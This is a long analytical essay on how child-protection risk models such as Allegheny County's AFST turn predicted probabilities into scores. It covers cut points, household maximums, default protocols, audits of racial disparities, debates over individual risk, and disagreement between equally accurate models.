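The lender picks a reference score, the odds it should stand for, and the number of points that doubles the odds. Suppose these are 600 points, odds of 50:1 and 20 points. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the log-odds, and this has to be worth 20 points:

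factor = 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85

A score of 600 has to correspond to 50:1, and ln 50 is 3.912:

offset = 600 − 28.85 × 3.912 = 487.1

A borrower with a 20% risk of default has an 80% chance of repaying, so the odds of repaying are 4:1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the score is 487.1 + 28.85 × 1.386, or about 527. As a quick check, odds of 1:1 give 487, and 4:1 is two doublings away, which adds 40 points.

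A child protection agency could use the same formula by counting a child who stays at home as "good". The advantage is that anyone who knows the three settings can convert a score back to a probability. A score of 527 gives odds of about 3.98:1 and a risk of 20.1%, so rounding to a whole number loses almost no precision. It is also easy to adjust for a change in the base rate. If the odds of a bad outcome double for everyone, every score should fall by 20 points, which the lender can do by changing the offset.

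The table puts several probabilities through all three conversions, with the invented cut points and bands from above.

| Probability | Ranked group | Fixed band | Log-odds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11 | Low | 554 |
| 20% | 17 | Medium | 527 |
| 24% | 18 | Medium | 520 |
| 40% | 20 | High | 499 |
| 80% | 20 | Very high | 447 |

The ranked scale separates 20% from 24%, which the bands don't, but gives the same score to 40% and 80%. The points separate all five but are the hardest to interpret without a table, because readers can't tell from "527" alone that the risk is one in five, and many people would find it odd that a dangerous case gets a low number.

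### What a score of 20 means in different places

A score of 20 on the AFST means that a child's predicted probability is in the top 5% of past child records. The score gives only this rank, so the share of such children who enter foster care has to come from outcome data. In the test data for version 2, that share was about 55%, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The test data covered only investigated children, so the share might be lower among all children who score 20. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, reports a share of less than 50% for the highest score, but that figure comes from the 2018 analysis of the first version.

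Wildeman reports that children in Douglas County with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of entering foster care within two years, while those with scores below 9 had a chance of under 5%. A score of 20 therefore meant a risk about 20 percentage points lower than in Allegheny, for the same outcome over the same period. The scores can differ this way without either tool being wrong, because the counties differ, the models differ in how well they separate cases, and a ranked score doesn't adjust for these differences. But a caseworker who moved from one county to the other would have to relearn what the scores mean.

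A score of 20 in Douglas County means the top 5% for greater Denver, not for the county itself. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated the cut points from referrals across greater Denver, where families are typically at higher risk, so Douglas families get more low scores than high ones. This was a reasonable choice, because if the developers had used Douglas referrals alone, some children would have got a 20 at probabilities that get an 18 or 19 under the regional cut points.

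The simplest remedy is to show the absolute rate next to the score. Douglas County's screen did this, with a chart of the predicted placement rate at every score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in a county that used a similar tool, shows a screen with a large 17 for the referral, the scores of the individual children and a plot of how often children at each score are removed within two years. With such a plot, staff can look up what a 17 means locally. (Whether they do so is a question for experiments on display.)

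### Equal steps on the scale, unequal steps in risk

Each step on a ranked scale from 1 to 20 contains the same number of past cases, but the steps can cover very different ranges of risk. Moving from 9 to 10 can therefore mean a smaller increase in risk than moving from 19 to 20, even though the two steps look equal. Most referred children have low probabilities, so the cut points are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. In Douglas County, the first eight scores together covered less than 5 percentage points of risk.

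Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two children who both score 19 may differ more in absolute risk than one who scores 6 and another who scores 10. In the invented county, two children who score 19 could have risks of 29% and 38%, a difference of 9 percentage points. Children in the middle of scores 6 and 10 have risks of about 4.7% and 8.2%, a difference of only 3.5 percentage points, but a screener would see scores four steps apart.

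Equal steps on the log-odds scale also change risk by different numbers of percentage points, as in the earlier example of a feature worth 0.7. Losing 20 points adds about 2 percentage points of risk from a score of 600 and about 17 from a score of 507.

Any scale that groups probabilities also gives different scores to some cases that are nearly the same. In the invented county, a child at 22.4% gets a 17 and a child at 22.6% gets an 18. That one point may matter a great deal, because in Allegheny County a score of 18 or more can trigger a default recommendation to investigate.

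The ACLU's auditors found real cases of this kind by looking for children whose records matched on every feature in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had any history of behavioural health care in the county's database. Children whose alleged perpetrator had that history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. One feature with one weight can have such different effects because of how ranked scores work.

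Suppose the feature adds 0.4 to the log-odds. A child at 9% rises about 4 percentage points to 12.9%, and the score in the invented county goes from 11 to 14. A child at 29% rises about 9 percentage points to 37.9%, but the score stays at 19. On the credit scale, the same feature would lower both children's scores by between 11 and 12 points.

This matters when someone tries to explain or contest a score. A mother's record may add three points to one family's score and a different number to another's, even if the two records are identical. A feature that doesn't change the score may still have affected the probability.

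### Cut points grow old

The cut points stay the same until someone replaces them. In 2021, when the ACLU obtained the weights of the AFST then in use, a score of 20 still meant the top 5% of test records from referrals made between 2010 and 2014. Those referrals came before Pennsylvania widened its reporting duty.

Old cut points can still be appropriate. If the model is still calibrated, a fixed cut point keeps each score tied to the same range of probabilities, so a 20 in 2021 means the same absolute risk as a 20 in 2014. But "top 5%" may no longer describe a score of 20. If families reported to the hotline have become riskier, more than 5% of children will now correctly score 20.

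The harder problem arises if the probabilities drift while the families stay the same. Several AFST features record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A database that covers more years will tend to contain more such people, so the model may give higher probabilities to families who are no more dangerous than before. Suppose this adds 0.3 to every child's log-odds in the invented county. If the probabilities within score 19 are spread evenly, the share of children who score 20 rises from 5% to about 8%. The placement rate among children who score 20 falls, because the extra children would have scored 19 under the old records.

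An agency can detect a shift by counting how many children get each score every month. Riskier families and fuller records both produce more scores of 20, so the agency can't identify the cause from the counts alone. To find it, the agency has to compare predictions with outcomes again, which takes at least two years for a two-year outcome.

Setting new cut points from recent cases would assign each score to 5% of children again and keep the workload steady, but a child's score might drop from 20 to 19 even though the probability hadn't changed. Keeping the old cut points preserves the link between score and probability but lets the workload vary. Either choice is defensible as long as staff know whether a 20 means a rank or a level of risk.

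A new model can change what every score means. Version 2 of the AFST replaced the first version at the end of 2018. It dropped public benefit records and most of the behavioural health data, and added birth records and the allegations themselves. A family whose records hadn't changed could get a different score after the switch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services redesigned the screen for the new version, partly to show staff that the model had changed. This was sensible because both versions used a scale of 1 to 20.

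### What grouping costs

We can calculate how much information a grouped score loses. Suppose a screener knows the average risk at each score and uses it as the forecast for every child with that score. A common measure of a forecast's quality is its squared error, (Y − forecast)², which is lower for better forecasts. Y is 1 if the child enters foster care and 0 if not.

If the forecast is the child's own calibrated probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). If the forecast is the group average m, it is

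p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The extra term is the squared distance between the child's probability and the group average. Its average over a group is the variance of p within that group. Grouping therefore raises the expected squared error by the average within-group variance. When the probabilities are calibrated, grouping never lowers that error.

Here is an invented example with eight children in two groups.

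| Group | Probabilities | Group average | Variance within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Higher | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |

The expected squared error is 0.136 with each child's own probability and 0.149 with the group averages. The increase of about 0.013 is the average of the two groups' variances. Giving every child the overall average of 0.275 would produce an error of 0.199. The model's probabilities reduce that error by 0.063, and grouping loses a fifth of the improvement. Almost all of the loss comes from the higher group, where children at 30% and 70% get the same forecast.

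Grouping probabilities into twenty scores loses much less information than grouping them into two. In the invented county, if probabilities are spread evenly within each score, grouping raises the squared error by only about 1%. More than nine tenths of that increase comes from score 20, which covers probabilities from 39% to 90%. The agency most needs to be right about the children in this top group, so an agency that wants a ranked scale would do better to split it and merge some groups at the bottom, where a step of one percentage point hardly matters.

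The calculation assumes that the individual probabilities are calibrated. If they are noisy or too extreme, grouping loses less and may even help, because the observed placement rate among several hundred children with the same score is often more reliable than a single model output.

It also assumes that the screener knows the average at each score. Someone who sees only a 17 might read it as 17 out of 20, or 85%. For a child whose true risk is 20%, that forecast raises the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.58. With a score from 1 to 20, leaving out what the numbers mean therefore can add far more error than dividing the probabilities into twenty groups.

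### Why agencies group anyway

The choice of twenty groups in Allegheny County doesn't seem to have been based on a calculation like this. In their report on the first version, Vaithianathan and colleagues mention "considerable debate and discussion" about how to present the scores to screeners, then immediately report the decision to use ventiles. A year later, Chouldechova and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the tool, wrote that a score from 1 to 20 had seemed more suitable than raw probabilities or a few coarse classes. They added in a footnote that this "was not a principled decision" and that the team was reconsidering it. Version 2 kept the twenty groups.

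ACLU cites that footnote in arguing more broadly that such design choices are policy decisions, which developers make without public debate. The audit also objects that the relative meaning of a score may differ starkly from how people understand it. Both criticisms seem fair. The conversion affects which families look alarming to a screener, and a county's residents could reasonably have a view on that. But the criticisms apply to any conversion, including a plain percentage, since someone still has to decide what level of risk justifies an investigation.

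There are better arguments for grouping than the ones the developers recorded. Greene and colleagues suggest that groups may make decisions more consistent, because judges might interpret the same raw probability differently. Some American states, including Kentucky, also require risk groups. The evidence for the consistency argument is a study of federal judges in New York, who attached different probabilities to legal standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". But the study can just as well support the opposite conclusion, because that phrase is a verbal label, and judges might also disagree about what "High" or "Medium" means. Greene and colleagues themselves note that there is little evidence that risk categories lead to better-informed decisions. Groups are more likely to produce consistency if the agency attaches an action to each one, but then the consistency comes from the rule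 that links groups to actions.

A stronger reason to use a ranked scale is to plan for limited capacity. If an agency has only enough senior supervisors to look closely at one investigation in ten, it can use the ranking to choose which ones. A band with fixed probability cutoffs might flag 4% of cases one month and 15% the next. According to Greene and colleagues, agencies often adjust risk levels until the distribution suits them, because a tool that rated 90% of people on probation as high risk would be useless for deciding whom to supervise closely.

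*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot that began in August 2021 and used the model only after the county had opened an investigation. The software alerted supervisors to the investigations in the top 10% by predicted risk of foster care placement, so they could give those cases extra attention. In test data, 56.9% of the children in that top tenth entered foster care within two years, compared with 9% of the rest. The top tenth contained 40.8% of all the children who entered foster care, about four times as many as a random tenth would. This ratio is known as lift, and Greene and colleagues recommend it over the AUC when an agency can act on only a fixed number of cases. Flagged children entered foster care at similar rates across the three largest racial and ethnic groups, with 58.0% of Black children, 56.2%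 of Hispanic children and 53.3% of White children doing so.

A cut-off by rank works well in Los Angeles because the top tenth is at high risk. It works less well if the outcome is rare. In the data for a pretrial tool that Greene and colleagues cite, only 3.8% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime. If that tool had the same lift as the Los Angeles model, about 15% of its top tenth would be arrested for a violent crime, and a judge who took "high risk" as a forecast would be wrong about the other 85%. Extra supervision for such a group might still be worthwhile, but jail would be much harder to justify.

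## One score for a whole family: maximums, colours and default rules

Neglect referrals in Allegheny County name 2.27 children on average, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The model scores each child separately, but the screener makes one decision about the whole referral and sees one result. The county uses the highest of the children's scores.

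Version 1 of the AFST took the highest score across all the children and both of its models, for placement and for new referrals. Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives an example with two children:

| | Placement model | Re-referral model |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 12 | 15 |
| Younger child | 7 | 11 |

The screener would see a 15, but couldn't tell from that number alone which child it belonged to, or that it predicted another call to the hotline rather than foster care. Version 2 dropped the re-referral model, so this family would get a 12 if the placement scores stayed the same.

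### What taking the highest score does to the scale

County policy has required staff to assess every child on a referral since before the AFST. The records mark some children as alleged victims, but the tool's developers called that marking "somewhat arbitrary", according to the ACLU's audit. A score for the alleged victim alone could therefore miss a sibling in more danger, and an average could obscure one child's high score if several siblings scored low. It seems reasonable to look at the child at greatest risk when deciding whether to send someone to the home.

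But the maximum changes what a score means. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children reached 18 would be

1 − 0.85ⁿ

This is 28% for two children, 39% for three and 56% for five. Siblings' scores are not independent, because siblings usually share parents, and the parents' jail records and earlier referrals count towards every child's score. If siblings always had identical scores, the chance would stay at 15% however many children there were. The truth lies somewhere in between. Version 2's rule for high-risk referrals, which requires a score of at least 18, covered 24% of referrals. (The comparison is rough, since the rule also has an age condition.)

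The ACLU's audit describes an invented family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the 5-year-old, but the family's score is 18, the highest of the three. Suppose the scores stand for placement risks of 4%, 8% and 25%, roughly as in the invented county used earlier. The average risk per child is about 12%. The chance that at least one child enters foster care is 1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.75, or about 34%, if the outcomes are independent. It is 25% if the younger two would only be removed along with the eldest. So the score of 18 greatly overstates the risk for the 5-year-old, but it may understate the chance that the county will remove at least one child.

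The maximum also ignores how many children are at risk. A family with one child at 18 and four at 3 gets the same score as a family with five children at 18. To get a family score, an agency could train a model on whole referrals, with the removal of any child as the outcome. The predicted probability would then apply to the whole referral, as the decision does.

### Colours, labels and default rules

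For most referrals, version 2 shows the highest score on a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. The screen also labels scores from 1 to 9 "Low", 10 to 14 "Medium" and 15 to 20 "High" (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*). The county chose these boundaries based on how often children with each score had entered foster care. No category comes with a recommended action.

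Some referrals instead trigger a default rule, which the county calls a protocol. The screener then sees a label in place of the number, and the software defaults to a decision.

| Label | Highest score | Ages of the children | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Risk Protocol | 18–20 | At least one under 16 | Investigate |
| Low-Risk Protocol, until October 2019 | 1–10 | All 12 or older | Screen out |
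| Low-Risk Protocol, from October 2019 | 1–12 | All 7 or older | Screen out |

(County documents disagree about whether a 16-year-old is young enough for the high-risk rule.)

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, version 1 already had a "mandatory screen-in" for the highest scores, but supervisors overrode about a quarter of these screen-ins. Version 2 introduced the low-risk and high-risk protocols. At first the low-risk protocol covered only 4% of referrals, so screeners saw a number for 72% of referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that after the county relaxed the conditions, the low-risk protocol applied to 8.7% of the children in neglect referrals and the high-risk protocol to 25.4%.

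The county calls the defaults "nudges". To close a high-risk referral without an investigation, a supervisor has to override the default and justify doing so in writing. Sending a low-risk referral for investigation seems to be easier. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that a screener can do it without a supervisor's approval, although Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say that it also takes a supervisor's override.

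Staff sometimes go against each default. In the year after October 2019, they screened out 18% of the children under the high-risk rule and investigated 19% of those under the low-risk rule. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page on the tool is therefore misleading when it says that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated".

The categories don't match the protocols well. A referral with a 16 is "High" but triggers no default. A referral with a 12 gets the "Low-Risk" label if the children are 8 and 10, but the screen shows a 12 in the "Medium" category if they also have a 6-year-old sibling who scores no higher. Treating young children more cautiously makes sense because they are less able to protect themselves or tell anyone what is happening. But "risk" on the screen then sometimes means the model's forecast and sometimes the forecast combined with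 an age rule.

Replacing the number with a label also removes information that a supervisor would want when considering an override. In the invented county, scores of 18 to 20 covered risks from 22.5% to 90%. The "High-Risk Protocol" label doesn't show where in that range a family falls, or whether one child or all of them reached 18. The label might still be useful if it stops staff from arguing over the difference between an 18 and a 19, but the county could get the same effect by showing the number next to the default.

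The score stays within the intake office. In 2018 the county gave its field screening unit access, but the investigators who take over a screened-in referral never see the score, nor do the caseworkers who may follow them. They also work in regional offices, away from the screeners. This separation matters because an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might be more willing to recommend removal, the outcome the model predicts. It can't prevent this entirely, since an investigator sent out on a thin allegation might guess that the score was high.

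### An audit by household

The ACLU did its audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The county gave them about 800 variables for roughly the same 2010 to 2014 records that the developers had used for version 2. It also gave them the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors mainly studied the version in use when they received the data in July 2021, which was a slight update of version 2. They calculated what the tool would have shown for the old referrals using several ways of combining the children's scores.

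When each child had a separate score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families had each score, except at 1 and 20. Using the highest score in each household raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households. Under the county's protocols, 33% of Black households would have been "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. Among referrals with five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households.

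Household size can't fully explain the higher scores of Black households, because the auditors found that Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size. Size may still contribute, since a household with more children has more chances of a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that referrals involving Black children tend to name more children. The auditors also counted a household as Black if the data recorded at least one person on the referral as Black, which is more likely in a large household.

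Another possible reason is how high scores are spread among families. For example, three families might have two children each, with two of the six children scoring high. Using each family's maximum score would flag one family if those two children are siblings and two families if they aren't. Two racial groups can therefore have the same distribution of children's scores but different shares of flagged households. The audit doesn't test whether this happened.

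The auditors also objected that the developers had tested the tool on individual children, although the county uses it on households. To see why this matters, suppose that the 15-year-old in the invented family enters foster care and the younger two don't. There are at least three ways to mark the tool's performance:

- Give each child a separate score and compare it with that child's outcome. The tool is right three times, since it flags only the 15-year-old.
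- Give all three children the family's label and compare it with each child's outcome. The tool is right once and raises two false alarms.
- Treat the family as one case and ask whether any child entered foster care. The tool is right once and makes no mistakes.

The audit compared six such combinations of scores and outcomes. The tool often did best when the auditors measured it child by child, as the developers had. With household scores, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher rate of false alarms and larger racial differences in performance. They also calculated a "cross-AUC", the chance that a randomly chosen child who was removed from home in one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen child in the other group who stayed at home. By this measure, the tool ranked Black people significantly less well under all six combinations.

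This criticism of the testing seems right, because supervisors act on the household label, and an AUC for individual children does not show how accurate that label is. The county could have reported both the AUC and the label's accuracy. The third way of marking is probably the fairest to the tool, because an investigation covers the whole household.

The figures of 33% and 20% show that the default applies more often to Black households, but not whether those households were at greater risk, and removals are a disputed measure of that risk. The auditors said they were not trying to decide whether the tool is "fair". HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) therefore has a stronger title than the audit supports.

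### The county's case for the tool

The auditors asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received none when they published. The ACLU of Florida says the auditors also asked the tool's designers and got no response. The county's public page links to its replies to an Associated Press article and to the writer Virginia Eubanks, but lists no reply to the audit.

The county has defended the tool in general terms, mostly by comparing it with earlier practice. Its own analysis found that staff without the tool had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two outside ethicists that not using a tool more accurate than current decisions would raise "significant ethical issues". In an Associated Press story republished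 by the Pulitzer Center, the county and the developers suggested that the tool could help staff "course correct" by weeding out meritless reports.

Better forecasts for individual children don't show that the maximum is the best way to combine them, so the objection about households remains unanswered. But it is fair to insist on a comparison with earlier practice. Screeners also treated Black and White families differently before they had a score, so the tool's effect depends on how decisions changed.

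### Whether racial gaps in decisions narrowed

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with it, which they disclose. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as White if it named at least one White child and no Black children. They then calculated

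change in gap = (Black rate − White rate) after August 2016 − (Black rate − White rate) before

Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than White ones. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. It fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. This suggests that the default to investigate caused much of the reduction, because it left screeners less room to treat high-scoring Black and White families differently.

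This method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. To relax that assumption for removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a comparison group. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points from 3.5, relative to the change in the comparison group. The 95% interval just includes zero, so this result is less certain than the one for screening.

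They also looked for signs that the county had narrowed the gap by neglecting children in danger. The share of referrals that staff screened out and in which a child was removed within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black ones, which is reassuring. But more investigations of high-scoring families ended without a removal. Those investigations may have been worthwhile if the families got useful help, but the data don't show whether they did.

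The overall screening gap dropped sharply in the year the tool came into use, then partly rebounded. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring referrals.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who evaluated the tool from Stanford University, covered a later period. They compared children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with children referred in the year from October 2019. After adjusting for risk category, age and other differences, they estimated these screen-in rates:

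| Children in neglect referrals | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.1% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| High-Risk Protocol | 51.6% | 58.7% | 78.3% | 77.6% |

Among high-risk children, the gap disappeared because screen-ins rose more for White children than for Black children. The overall gap fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a widening of 0.2 points to a narrowing of 3.3. The county reports the overall change as a 32% reduction in its 2024 research summary. It also reports there that the AFST cut the gap among the highest-risk referrals by 83%, a figure from an earlier draft of Rittenhouse and colleagues' paper. The figure in the published version is 65%.

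The high-risk rows need not contradict the audit. If 33% of Black households are high risk and their screen-in rate rises by 18.9 percentage points, the county investigates about 6.2 more of every 100 Black households. If 20% of other households are high risk and their rate rises by 26.7 points, it investigates about 5.3 more of every 100. The calculation is rough because it combines household shares from one source with rates for children from another. But it shows that a default rule can apply equally to all high-scoring families and still add proportionally more investigations of Black families.

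The unadjusted figures in the Stanford evaluation point the same way. The screen-in rate rose from 42.2% to 43.2% for White children and from 49.0% to 56.6% for Black children, so the raw gap doubled from 6.7 to 13.5 percentage points. The tool may not have caused this increase. Before September 2017, staff usually screened out new referrals about families with an open case. The county then began to screen them in, at first for a scaled-down investigation and from July 2019 usually for a full one. The pandemic also began partway through the later period. Rittenhouse and colleagues left out families with open cases, used only data from before the pandemic and found that the raw gap had narrowed. Their result is better evidence about the tool's first three years than the Stanford figures are about the fourth.

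The two Stanford results also measure different things. The adjusted gap compares Black and White children in the same risk category, so it leaves out any difference that arises because more Black children are in the high-risk category. This comparison is right if the score measures danger equally well for both groups. But if the score partly reflects how closely public agencies have watched a family, the adjustment hides some of the disparity the audit was meant to detect.

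## How much a score can say about one family

A supervisor who sees a score of 20 from version 2 of the AFST, and knows that about 55% of children with that score in the test data entered foster care, has two reasons to be unsure about the child in this referral. The 55% is an estimate, and another batch of records might have produced a different figure. Even if 55% is exactly right for children who score 20, this child may or may not enter foster care. More data would make the estimate for the group more precise, but wouldn't show what will happen to this child.

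### The rate for everyone with the same score

Allegheny County Department of Human Services tested the model on 13,577 records, or about 680 for each of the twenty scores. The usual 95% interval for a rate p among n unrelated cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 680, the margin is 3.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 51% to 59%.

Siblings widen the margin of error, because a judge who removes one child will often remove a brother or sister too. The 680 records therefore contain less information than records of 680 unrelated children would. As an extreme case, suppose all the children with a score of 20 came in sibling groups of 2.27, the average for neglect referrals, and siblings always had the same outcome. The data would then be equivalent to about 300 independent cases, and the margin would grow to 5.6 points. Repeated referrals of the same child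 have a similar effect.

Low scores have narrower intervals, but the uncertainty is larger relative to the rate. If 7 of 680 children with a score of 1 entered foster care, the observed rate would be 1.0%. Wilson's formula, a refinement that works better for rates near zero, gives an interval from 0.5% to 2.1%.

An analyst can narrow these intervals by using the trend across scores. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, did this for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In category 5, 41 of 116 people reoffended, or 35%. The interval is 27% to 44% using that category alone, and 27% to 35% using a logistic regression across all nine. The observed rate is now at the top of the interval, and the extra precision depends on the assumption that each step up in category adds the same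 amount to the log-odds.

All these intervals allow only for chance variation in the test data, and not for anything that has changed since the county collected them.

### The dispute over individual risk

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that tools like the VRAG reveal almost nothing about an individual. Imrey and Dawid recount that Hart and colleagues gave category 5 an interval of 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for one member of it. They concluded that margins this wide made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

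They obtained both intervals from Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the rate p. The calculation for the group used p = 0.35 and n = 116, and the one for the individual kept p at 0.35 but changed n to 1. Setting n to 1 for a child with an AFST score of 20 would give an interval from 7% to 96%.

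This calculation is wrong. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so a sample of one can't have a rate of 35%, as Imrey and Dawid point out. The formula also fails when it uses the person's actual outcome. If the true risk is 20%, a person who reoffends produces an interval that starts at 21%, which excludes the true risk. That happens one time in five, so the 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, the formula estimates the rate in the group that the sample came from, whatever the value of n.

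In *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, Mossman and Sellke (2007) also objected to setting n to 1. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) admitted that their method had problems, which they blamed on how developers had built the tools. But they stood by their conclusion, arguing that if the margins for individuals are not large, they must be unknown or incalculable.

They are right that the margins cannot be calculated, and Imrey and Dawid show why. Two large groups could both have a 60% reoffending rate, one because everyone in it has a 60% risk and the other because 60% of its members are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If a researcher draws two people at random from either group, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that only one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities match for samples of any size, so one outcome per person can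 never show which group a sample came from. Repeated observations of each person could, just as doctors can estimate one patient's own risk of migraine by counting attacks over many months.

Likewise, the outcomes of the 680 children would look the same whether each had a 55% chance of entering foster care or 55% of them were certain to enter it and the rest certain not to. The psychologists' later papers could not solve this problem. In one, they calculated intervals for 90 sexual offenders, 16 of whom had a new investigation, charge or conviction. Imrey and Dawid point out that these were ordinary confidence intervals for people with the same score, and that they were wide because the sample was small.

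A score can be useful for a decision about one person even if nobody can calculate that person's own margin of error. Mossman (2015) argues this in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* with an example of nine jars of pennies, using numbers from the VRAG data. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from a jar will come from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from jar 4, one sister values a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver penny at 17 cents. She can't know where the next penny will come from, but she can still judge that the ticket isn't worth 50 cents.

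Mossman and Sellke apply similar reasoning to the interval for a group. If an agency investigates when the risk is above 20%, knowing the exact rate for a score of 20 wouldn't change its decision, because the whole interval lies above that threshold. For a score with an observed rate of 21%, the interval of roughly 18% to 24% includes the threshold. The true rate might then be below 20%, but following the best estimate is still sensible.

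So the argument from margins of error fails. It would also rule out professional judgement, since nobody can calculate such a margin for a caseworker's opinion either. The warning against reading 55% as a prediction that this child will enter foster care still holds, because 45% of children with the same score did not.

### What a probability for one person can mean

The sisters know only which jar a penny came from, but a screener has also heard the caller, which makes it harder to say which group's rate applies. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding detail about Karl doesn't reliably solve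 it, because the group of matching students shrinks until only Karl is left.

Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with a forecast for each person and asking how the forecasts must relate to outcomes. He requires calibration in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as all children with an earlier referral and a teenage parent. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this standard, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This result holds only relative to that information. It also concerns an endless series of cases, so it doesn't determine the probability for any single child.

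Suppose 100 children each have a 20% risk of entering foster care, based on their records. For 40 of them, the caller gives a detailed first-hand account, and 35% of those children enter foster care, compared with 10% of the other 60. In total, 14 + 6 = 20 children enter care, so 20% is correct for someone who has only the records. Someone who has also heard the calls should say 35% for children in the first group and 10% for the rest. None of these figures is a child's "true" risk. Dawid argues against judging forecasts by how close they come to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things".

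A screener who knows something relevant that the model doesn't therefore has a legitimate reason to depart from the score. But Dawid cautions that the more detailed the information, the harder it is to make calibrated forecasts from it, and that confident professional judgements can be far from valid. He thinks it may be worth basing forecasts on only a few characteristics, perhaps ones specified by law, to make them more reliable.

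### Equally accurate models can disagree

Imrey and Dawid accept a different objection to risk scores, that two sound tools may rate the same person differently with no objective reason to prefer either. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, makes the same point about medicine. Researchers now call this predictive multiplicity, and call the set of models with near-best performance the Rashomon set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces predictive multiplicity to developers' choices of data, features and type of model, to noise in the data and to randomness in training.

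Two models can give the same yes-or-no answers but very different probabilities for the same case. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models agree on the answers for 400 artificial cases, but one gives a particular case a probability of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%.

Allegheny County had three such models to choose from when it prepared version 2:

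| Model | AUC | Referrals flagged as high risk | Share of referrals with a placement that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 57.4% |

(Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.) The county acknowledged that the models flagged different families but did not report how many. Based on the table, LASSO and XGBoost must disagree on at least 2.4% of referrals, the difference between their totals. They could disagree on as many as about 45% if they shared only the few placements that, according to the last column, both must have flagged. The true figure is probably much closer to 2.4% than to 45%, since both models learned from the same records, but the county could easily have counted it.

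There are several ways to measure such disagreement for one child. Suppose an agency's model gives a child 18%, four equally accurate alternatives give 16%, 19%, 22% and 27%, and the threshold for a flag is 20%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes three measures that apply here:

- The prediction range is the highest probability minus the lowest, or 11 percentage points.
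- The discrepancy is the share of alternatives that conflict with the agency's own model, or two out of four.
- The pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of models that give different answers, or six out of ten.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in their random sample of 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When the models also differed in method, measurement definitions and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span was 39 points, although the average AUC was still above 0.9. With a threshold of 10% for recommending surgery, 11% of these models disagreed with the majority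 about a typical patient, compared with 1% when only the sample varied.

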